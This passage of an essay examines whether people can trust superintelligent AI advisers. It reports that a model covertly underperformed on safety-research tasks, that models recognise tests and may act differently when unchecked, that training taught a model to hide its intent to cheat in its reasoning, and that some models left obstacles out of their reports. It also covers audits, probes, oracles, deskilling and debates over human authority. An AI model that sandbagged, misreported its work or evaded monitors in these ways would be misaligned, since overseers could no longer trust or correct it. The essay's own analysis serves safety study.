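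OpenAI then removed certain attempts to see what accounted for the difference.

| Attempts included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without those in which the model's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without those in which it expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore comes from attempts in which the model expressed some doubt but neither refused nor recorded a decision to do less. Many of the tasks involved work that can look harmful out of context, such as training a model to evade monitoring. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50 percent larger. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically trying to obstruct safety research. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation but cannot rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

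*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, collects reactions to the report. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" considers the underlying drive not very malicious. The researcher Neel Nanda replies that an aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help. Nanda's point matters more for an adviser, because a company that asks for a thorough search for a drug's side effects and gets a cursory one will draw the wrong conclusion from the short list, regardless of why the search fell short.

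Training may have encouraged the behaviour. The gap was almost zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to six points. In one test, a program that had graded Astra's work during training also tended to score quietly reduced help above both a refusal and the full job. OpenAI has not established that this grader was the cause. If it was, Astra's case is as much an example of learning to win approval as of hidden aims, which shows how hard it can be to infer a motive from misleading behaviour.

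### Why a good record may not carry over

All of these cases came to light because somebody could check the work. That leads to a general argument against relying on an adviser's record:

1. People can find out whether an adviser is honest only where they can check its advice, so their trust rests on those cases.
2. The adviser can tell those cases from the others.
3. The adviser may behave differently in the others.
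4. A good record in the checkable cases is therefore weak evidence about the rest.

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its adviser is honest only when someone can check. Such an adviser would pass 1,000 checks out of 1,000, and so would a fully honest one of equal ability. A perfect record therefore leaves the chance at 10 percent, and another million checks of the same kind would not change it.

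An AI adviser can mislead people without having a hidden aim. Training on approval corrects the mistakes that graders notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the system can end up reliable where people can check its advice and unreliable elsewhere.

The claim about trust is nearly true by definition, but it has exceptions. The paired tests for flattery and withheld effort can reveal a problem even on questions that nobody can answer, because they compare results that should not differ.

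There is good evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. The researchers confirmed no case of sabotage, but two Claude models could distinguish tests from real use when asked to. Newer models more often mention that they may be in a test. Transformer, a news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned this much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Apollo Research considered its tests of Astra less informative as a result. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found still more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

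Recognising when nobody can check its advice may be easier for a superintelligent adviser than recognising a test, because the adviser would only have to estimate what its reviewers know.

It is less clear whether models then behave differently. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Argon's reason for not tampering with a compiler, the software that turns code into a working program: "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Argon behaved well, but its fear of exposure gives little reason to trust it where exposure is unlikely.

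In contrast, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. So behaviour can differ between the two settings without being worse in real use, and a model's record in one setting may carry over in part to the other. But most of the people using these models could presumably still notice a problem afterwards, so the result is of little help in judging advice that no evidence will ever confirm or refute.

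#### Delayed audits

One response is to stop the adviser from knowing which cases people can check. A regulator could question it about drug trials that have finished but whose results are still secret. To the adviser these look like open questions, but the regulator already has the answers. An adviser that misleads people in one such case out of 100 has a 95 percent chance of giving at least one misleading answer to 300 questions.

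The number of test questions needed rises quickly if they are poorly disguised. An adviser that recognises nine in ten of these questions, and answers those honestly, will mislead on only one in 1,000, so the regulator would need about 3,000 questions. OpenAI has the same difficulty when it copies real conversations and has a model continue them. The tasks are genuine, but if the simulated tools return inconsistent results, the model can work out that it is being tested.

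Auditors can also check forecasts against later events. Pension trustees, for example, can seal an adviser's forecasts today and score them in 2036. If the adviser expects this and a later penalty matters to it, it can never safely mislead. But by the time the trustees learn whether the forecasts were right, they will have had the money invested for ten years and will be using a different system.

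Some advice, such as which of two treatments to give one patient, can never be shown to be right or wrong, and an AI adviser would be able to identify such cases as well as the doctor can. Audits work best for forecasts and repeatable research, and worst for advice about single cases.

#### Honesty training

Developers can also try to train the adviser to be honest whether or not anyone can check. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research tested models for "covert actions", defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task, and found them in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of test cases for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

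The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the thirtyfold reduction. Later models have not become steadily more honest. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done during a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The GPT-6.2 models it did release were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

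Training can also teach a model to hide what it does. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised an OpenAI model when its written reasoning showed an intent to cheat on programming tasks. The model went on cheating but mostly hid its intent. Google reported a similar case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), in which a training run accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty worked. Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

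Honesty training is also open to the argument it is meant to answer, because a developer can recognise honesty, and so reward it, only in cases that somebody can check. Honesty learned in those cases may well extend to cases that nobody can check, as it often does in people, but only evidence from the latter could confirm it.

#### Reading a model's internal states

A developer can record all of a model's internal activity while it answers a question. If that activity differed between honest and dishonest answers, people could detect a misleading recommendation without knowing the right one. This would undermine the claim that trust has to rest on cases where people can check the answer.

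The simplest method is a linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it using a model with three artificial neurons. Researchers give the model many texts about cats and average each neuron's activity, which might produce 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those numbers define a direction, and the further new activity lies in that direction, the more likely the model is processing something about cats. A lie detector would use the average difference in activity between honest and dishonest answers.

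In early work on lie detection, more elaborate methods generally did no better than simpler ones. Wen and colleagues also found that a probe that could detect deliberately planted deception failed on the persuasive wrong answers their training had produced. This is a serious weakness, because researchers have to build the detector from examples they already know to be deceptive, and the deception they need to catch may look different inside the model.

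In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, announced that its priorities had shifted over the past year. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from reverse-engineering whole models to solving particular problems.

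These tools are increasingly needed because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The method that exposed GPT-4's insider trading would reveal less about a model that never wrote down its reasons.

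Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms if misleading advice were rare. Suppose an adviser misleads in one case out of 1,000, and a detector catches 90 percent of those cases but also flags 1 percent of honest answers. Only about one alarm in 12 would be real. A hospital could still use the alarms to choose which recommendations to investigate, which would take much less work than investigating all of them.

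None of the three responses refutes the argument, but they leave different gaps. An adviser that fooled a disguised audit might still trigger a detector, and one whose internal activity looked normal might still fail when the sealed results came out. Using them together makes sense, provided that developers don't train the adviser to pass the audits or avoid triggering the detector, because a check used in training would no longer provide independent evidence.

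### Systems built only to answer

Some researchers would prefer to build advisers that have less reason to mislead. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "oracle" for a system that only answers questions, rather than carrying out commands or acting freely. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, had already examined the idea. An oracle needs no control over machines, money or other software, and people can put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate with each other.

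An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, can still do harm through its answers. If training rewards accurate predictions, the oracle can score well by forecasting events correctly or by giving answers that influence events and make them easier to predict.

#### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose an oracle forecasts whether patients in intensive care will die, and doctors stop aggressive treatment when the forecast risk is very high. Among one group of patients, 60 percent die if this treatment continues and 99 percent die if it stops. A forecast of 60 percent would be accurate because doctors would continue treatment, and a forecast of 99 percent would also be accurate because they would stop it.

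A common way to score forecasts is the average squared error. When a forecast of probability *p* comes true with that same probability,

average squared error = p × (1 − p)

The error is 0.24 for the 60 percent forecast and about 0.01 for the 99 percent one. Training to minimise this error would favour the forecast that leads to more deaths, even though causing deaths is not part of the system's objective. Comparing the forecasts with outcomes would not expose the problem, because the forecasts match what happens. The danger is greatest when developers keep training the oracle on results that its own forecasts have influenced. Records from before the hospital used the oracle are free of that influence.

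Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a remedy called a counterfactual oracle:

1. People ask about something they will be able to observe later.
2. The oracle writes its answer.
3. In a small random share of cases, a device hides the answer from everyone. A program later compares it with what happened, and that gives the oracle its score.
4. In all other cases people read the answer, and the oracle gets no score.

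The oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. In the intensive care example, doctors who haven't seen a forecast continue treatment, and 60 percent of patients die. The scoring now favours the right forecast, because a forecast of 60 percent has an average squared error of 0.24, while one of 99 percent has an error of 0.39.

The method has drawbacks. If the device hides one answer in 100, then 1,000 questions give only ten scores, and in those ten cases people have to manage without the advice. The answers also describe what will happen if nobody reads them, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what will happen with each option.

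Armstrong and O'Rorke also propose restricting the oracle to choosing from a short list that people have written. If a doctor lists three acceptable treatments, the worst the oracle can do is pick the least good of the three. But it can't suggest a treatment the doctor hasn't thought of, which would be a superintelligent adviser's most valuable contribution.

#### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system that has no goals at all. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each is. The other answers questions by averaging over the theories:

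probability of an answer = sum over all theories of (probability of the theory × probability of the answer if that theory is true)

If a theory with a probability of 70 percent implies that a drug cures 80 percent of patients, and a rival with a probability of 30 percent implies 40 percent, the system estimates a patient's chance of a cure at 68 percent (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40). A user can also see that the theories disagree, which a single figure would not show.

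The design addresses each cause of misleading advice. Averaging across theories discourages confident errors because the system cannot ignore a plausible rival theory. Training does not reward the system for winning approval, so it has no incentive to flatter or persuade. The system treats a written statement as evidence that someone made a claim, which may or may not be true, so it should not pick up the writer's motives through imitation. A system without goals also has no hidden aim that could distort its advice.

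A real system may not have these properties. Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum, and people may not be able to tell how good the approximation is on questions they cannot check. The same gap in the evidence limits other advisers, although there would be less reason to expect this system to make errors that serve a purpose.

#### Advice that acts through people

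A more basic objection to every system of this kind is that people can order drugs or sell shares on an oracle's advice, even though the oracle cannot do so itself. If a hospital follows almost all of its oracle's recommendations, patients receive nearly the same treatment as if the oracle controlled the pharmacy. Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most likely achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger. One use they propose for Scientist AI is to estimate the harm from another system's planned action and block the action if the estimate is too high.

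The objection is right that a system's form does not make its advice safe, but oracles still offer some protection because the human step takes time and lets people refuse. How much depends partly on the kind of answer. A forecast of next year's inflation leaves the trustees to decide what to do, and other forecasters can dispute it. A 500-step procedure for making a new drug could far more easily contain a harmful step that nobody recognises, and the chemists who follow it may contribute little except manual work. People can reduce this risk by asking for the procedure in parts that they can test separately, and by not carrying out any part whose purpose nobody can establish.

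## Loss of skill and the question of who decides

Chemists who only follow an oracle's procedures get little practice at designing their own. Any reviewer who relies on an AI adviser faces the same problem, and if their skills decline, they will be less able to notice bad advice.

*Ontological deskilling* describes a common account of how automation erodes doctors' skills. Doctors who hand a task to a machine have fewer chances to practise it and learn from correction, and their job shifts from doing the work to monitoring it. Trainees may never acquire the skill. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, consider aviation the best-established example. Cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to follow the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next, which matters most when the automation fails.

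A shortage of successors takes longer to appear. Suppose a profession has 3,000 members with 30-year careers, so that 100 retire each year. If it halves its intake to 50 a year, it still has 2,500 members after ten years but only 1,500 after 30. If training takes ten years, reversing the cut produces no extra specialists for a decade.

Park sees the start of such a decline in American mathematics. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake in the subject by more than half. Budget problems are the main cause, but Park thinks the idea that machines can now do mathematics also contributes. Park believes recorded lectures and AI tutors would not preserve the skill, just as nobody would attempt open-heart surgery after only watching videos of it.

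### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence that experienced doctors lose skill after working with AI comes from Poland. In a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system that points out possible growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial that had the system on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with unaided examinations from the three months after.

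| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system arrived | 795 | 28.4 percent |
| Afterwards, with the system off | 648 | 22.4 percent |
| Afterwards, with the system on | 734 | 25.3 percent |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average, so they had already learned the skill.

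Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, calls the missing data and the likely remaining differences between the patients major concerns.

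Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection from 36.7 to 44.7 percent, yet in Poland detection with the system on was no better than before it was introduced, as the last row of the table shows. Either the doctors' own performance had fallen so far that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed.

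Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change for unrelated reasons in so short a time. But if those skills were that stable, it would also be surprising for AI to destroy them in three months. A lapse in attention is more plausible, and the researchers suggest that the doctors became less focused and less motivated. Attention might recover within days of removing the system, without the retraining that a lost skill would need.

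A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline. It ran from 2021 to 2023 at a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates improved and the others stayed about the same. The study also has weaknesses, since it covered only one centre and analysed only 4,712 of nearly 19,000 patients.

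The largest study so far, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, June 2026), compared 42 American veterans' hospitals and clinics that received AI devices with 97 that did not. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the sites that received the devices and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others. The result shows that AI can help in ordinary practice, but the researchers did not know which examinations had used it, so they could not measure what the doctors could do alone. They describe the effect on skill as undetermined. A quarter of the 124 doctors who answered a survey worried about relying on the devices too much, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

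Few other studies in medicine measure this. *Augmentation or erosion?* appraised nine main studies in 2026, and only the Polish one tested how doctors performed without AI after they had worked with it.

### Experiments on learning

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then removed it without warning for the final problems. In the larger of two experiments, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for the others. The gap was larger in the first experiment (57 against 74 percent), but that experiment's rules for excluding participants may have left weaker people in the AI group.

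How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who mostly asked it for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a randomised study by Bastani and colleagues with a similar result. School pupils who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI did worse afterwards without it, but a version that guided them instead of answering largely prevented the harm. The paper also cites a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students whose homework marks rose after they adopted AI while their closed-book exam marks fell.

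Good results with AI can hide a lack of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles solved fewer per minute without it than their assisted scores had suggested. According to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, an editorial on the veterans' study raises a similar worry that the device could hide trainee doctors' lack of skill until they have to work without it.

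### Skills that people may no longer need

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports an example from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in the United States. Chehade once worried that young surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations would not know how to open a patient's abdomen when complications arose. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

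Earlier experience with calculators supports Chehade's optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They add that generative AI might differ because it takes over composing the argument as well as doing the arithmetic, but they regard this as a hypothesis.

Even a real loss of skill can be worth accepting. Suppose doctors' detection rate rises by 4 percentage points when an AI system is on and falls by 6 points when it is off. Patients as a whole still benefit if the system is on for more than 60 percent of examinations. If it is on for 99 percent, occasional breakdowns only reduce the average gain from 4 points to 3.9.

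The calculation leaves out a system that keeps running but gives bad advice. Everyone notices a breakdown, but only a skilled reviewer can detect this kind of failure. In the earlier example, letting three doctors overrule the AI only when they all disagreed with it raised accuracy from 98 to 98.2 percent. If loss of skill cut each doctor's own accuracy from 80 to 70 percent, the same rule would lower overall accuracy to 96 percent. Chehade's surgeons gave up one way of repairing complications after they had found another. Doctors would similarly need another way to check the AI before giving up the ability to judge a diagnosis themselves.

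A hospital could preserve the skill by switching the adviser off in one examination in 20, chosen at random. If detection fell by 4 percentage points in those examinations, doctors would miss adenomas in about two more patients per 1,000, but the hospital could see whether its doctors were getting worse. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known results would avoid these misses, though doctors may pay more attention when they know they are being tested.

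### From advice to handover

Loss of skill is one way in which an adviser can end up in charge without anyone deciding that it should be. A more general argument goes as follows:

1. The adviser is usually right.
2. People who depart from its advice and turn out to be wrong therefore find their choice hard to defend.
3. Organisations that follow the advice do better than rivals that do not.
4. People end up approving almost everything, and the human decision becomes a formality.

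An adviser that is usually right may still be wrong about a particular patient. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard point out that real patients often have illnesses, circumstances or goals unlike those in clinical trials. They conclude that departing from the technically correct answer "is often good medicine", as quoted in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). A superintelligent adviser could probably allow for unusual illnesses better than a doctor could. The objection is strongest for patients' goals, because the adviser would still have to learn those from the patients.

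How hard it is for a doctor to defend departing from the AI's advice depends on the rules. A doctor who records that the patient refused surgery has a good defence whatever happens next. A hospital could require doctors to give reasons for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it, so that agreeing was no longer easier. This would help only if the reasons were the doctor's own, and a doctor in a hurry could copy the AI's. Courts tend to compare doctors with their competent colleagues. Once most colleagues follow the AI, a doctor who does not will look careless, which makes the second step hard to resist.

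The third step assumes that people can see who does better. Theo Zanos, who heads the AI division of the American hospital group Northwell Health, told Newsweek's AI Health Summit that "a doctor that uses AI will replace a doctor that doesn't". That may be true where results are quick and clear. But a pension fund that ignored a good adviser might not fall measurably behind for decades, and funds that used the adviser would lose much of their advantage as others started using it too. Regulators can also impose the same limits on all competitors, but no regulator can impose them on rival countries.

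A doctor who studies 200 recommendations and rejects only one, for a good reason, is still making decisions. But the hospital cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether a doctor is doing this or has stopped reading. It could find out by occasionally inserting a recommendation with a known flaw and stopping it before it reached a patient.

To keep control of decisions, people must also be able to work without the AI. Park warns of systems that are right often enough to become indispensable before anyone understands them. A hospital whose doctors can no longer diagnose without AI depends on it, even if they still sign every decision. The hospital has the legal right to withdraw the AI, but doing so would harm its patients.

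### Responsibility without control

The person who signs may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

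One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of an aircraft they seldom flew by hand at that height. The pilots made mistakes, but the design of the cockpit and years of reliance on automation had helped make those mistakes likely.

A doctor who approves a superintelligent system's recommendation could be in the same position. Suppose the system misses a rare drug interaction that no doctor could have known about, and the patient dies. The doctor's signature makes it easy to treat the death as a human error, and if investigators stop there, the system will not be repaired. The developer and the hospital had more control than the doctor, because they chose how to test the system and which patients to use it on.

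A doctor who ignores a patient's recorded allergy has the knowledge and the power to prevent the harm, and deserves some of the blame. The fair rule is to divide responsibility according to what each party could have done to prevent the harm. When no reviewer can judge a decision, most of the responsibility falls on the people who built, bought and licensed the AI adviser.

### Knowing the consequences and choosing among them

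People would still need to make some decisions even if the AI adviser's forecasts were perfect. Suppose the adviser correctly predicts that a patient will live six more years in good health with a drug, or eight years with a serious disability after an operation. If the patient considers a year with the disability worth 90 percent of a healthy year, the operation is worth 7.2 healthy years and is the better choice. At 70 percent, it is worth 5.6, and the drug is better. Medical knowledge cannot settle which figure is right for this patient.

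Most recommendations mix the two kinds of question.

| Decision | Question of fact | Question of value | Who may answer the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | How long and how well will the patient live with each option? | How much is a longer life with a disability worth? | The patient |
| Pension fund | How likely is each portfolio to fall short? | How much risk is a higher expected pension worth? | The trustees, for the members |
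| Drug candidate | How often will the drug harm trial volunteers? | Which risks are acceptable for the possible benefit? | The volunteers and the regulator |
| Theorem | Is the proof valid? | Is the problem worth the effort? | Mathematicians and those who fund them |

An AI adviser might also predict what a patient would choose, perhaps more accurately than the patient could. That would be useful if the patient were unconscious. But when patients can speak, a correct prediction does not give anyone else the right to choose for them, and people sometimes discover what they want only by having to choose.

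In practice, questions of fact and questions of value are hard to separate. An adviser that reports only the chance of survival leaves out disability, and so treats it as unimportant. A patient who wants to make the value judgement should therefore ask how each option would affect daily life, and what the system would have recommended under different priorities.

### Four positions on authority

Parsons and Rodman want doctors to keep owning treatment decisions. They expect AI to keep improving at diagnosis, but argue that someone has to accept the risk of acting under uncertainty and answer for the result. A doctor who will face the patient again weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose. They add that doctors own a decision only if they still reason about it. This condition guards against the moral crumple zone, but a doctor who cannot follow a superintelligent system's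 reasons may be unable to meet it. Having a stake can also distort a decision, as when doctors order needless tests to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Gholinejad argues more broadly that authority should not depend on capability at all. An AI agent may be the best at forecasting where a choice will lead, but that does not give it the right to make the choice. In a software project, that right belongs to the owners, who answer for the costs, the risks and the obligations to users. Gholinejad thinks that as AI improves, people should keep the authority they have and need less effort to exercise it. The strength of this argument is that it does not depend on people being good at deciding. Adults may refuse treatment against excellent advice, and voters may reject the better economic plan. The argument gives less support to a doctor who overrules good advice about a patient's treatment, because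 the right to choose belongs to the patient.

The case for letting AI decide is strongest where it has been shown to be better than the human expert. In the earlier example, a doctor who insists on their own judgement gives the wrong treatment to 20 patients in 100, while the AI gives it to 2. The 18 additional patients who get the wrong treatment gain nothing from a human having made the mistake. People already delegate decisions to experts they cannot check, and a patient who knowingly chooses an AI's judgement over a doctor's is exercising authority. But this argument requires evidence that the AI is better. Trials can provide that evidence for common treatments, but not for decisions whose results are too rare, slow or disputed to measure. The argument also requires that people can take decisions back from the AI.

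Opponents of building superintelligence doubt that people could control it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability that AI will end humanity at 99.999999 percent and sees not building it as the only way to avoid this, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's CEO says "we do not understand"*. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

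No evidence could justify a probability as precise as Yampolskiy's, but the argument does not depend on that precision. A hospital can replace a bad adviser, but people might get no second chance with a system that resisted correction. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the risk that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent and saying that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The danger would also fall on people who never agreed to it. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying dangerous technology without the public's consent.

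If superintelligent AI is delayed, people will die of diseases it might have cured. A ban on general superintelligent systems would do much less harm if the narrow medical systems that Suleyman favours can deliver most of the benefit. In Business & Finance's *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2026), he rules out systems that can endlessly improve themselves and change their own purposes. A ban would also have to hold in every country able to build a general superintelligent system.

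### The dispute of November 2026

The heads of AI companies have argued over these positions in public. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on a view said to be common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the Axios article cited people familiar with internal discussions, who said some employees close to Amodei think humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this and said it trains its Claude models to preserve human control.

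Anthropic's rivals had already spoken against handing control to AI, without naming the company. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Earlier that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

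Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he applied the second position above to politics, comparing government by AI to autocracy. Autocrats have always claimed to decide faster and better than democracies. Amodei doubts that they do, but says that people should not give up self-determination even if they did, and that the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

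*Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much, and that Microsoft's Suleyman agreed. The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. In February he had said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and in late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and give orders to humans.

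The February remark need not contradict the denial. Castro (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguishes between AI that governs people and AI that carries out a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Voters can still ban an AI driver from the roads. The 2024 prediction is harder to reconcile with the denial, though predicting something does not mean endorsing it.

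None of the executives publicly defended handing government over to AI, but they say less about decisions that fall between driving a car and running a country. A health ministry that asks an AI system which treatments to fund is giving it a task, but the system's ranking also determines whose illnesses the state will pay to treat. Amodei thinks governments, society, companies and individuals should share decisions about how much autonomy AI gets, depending on the use, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*. The health ministry could let the system estimate what each treatment would achieve, while elected politicians decide in public how to weigh a year of life for one group of patients against a year for another.
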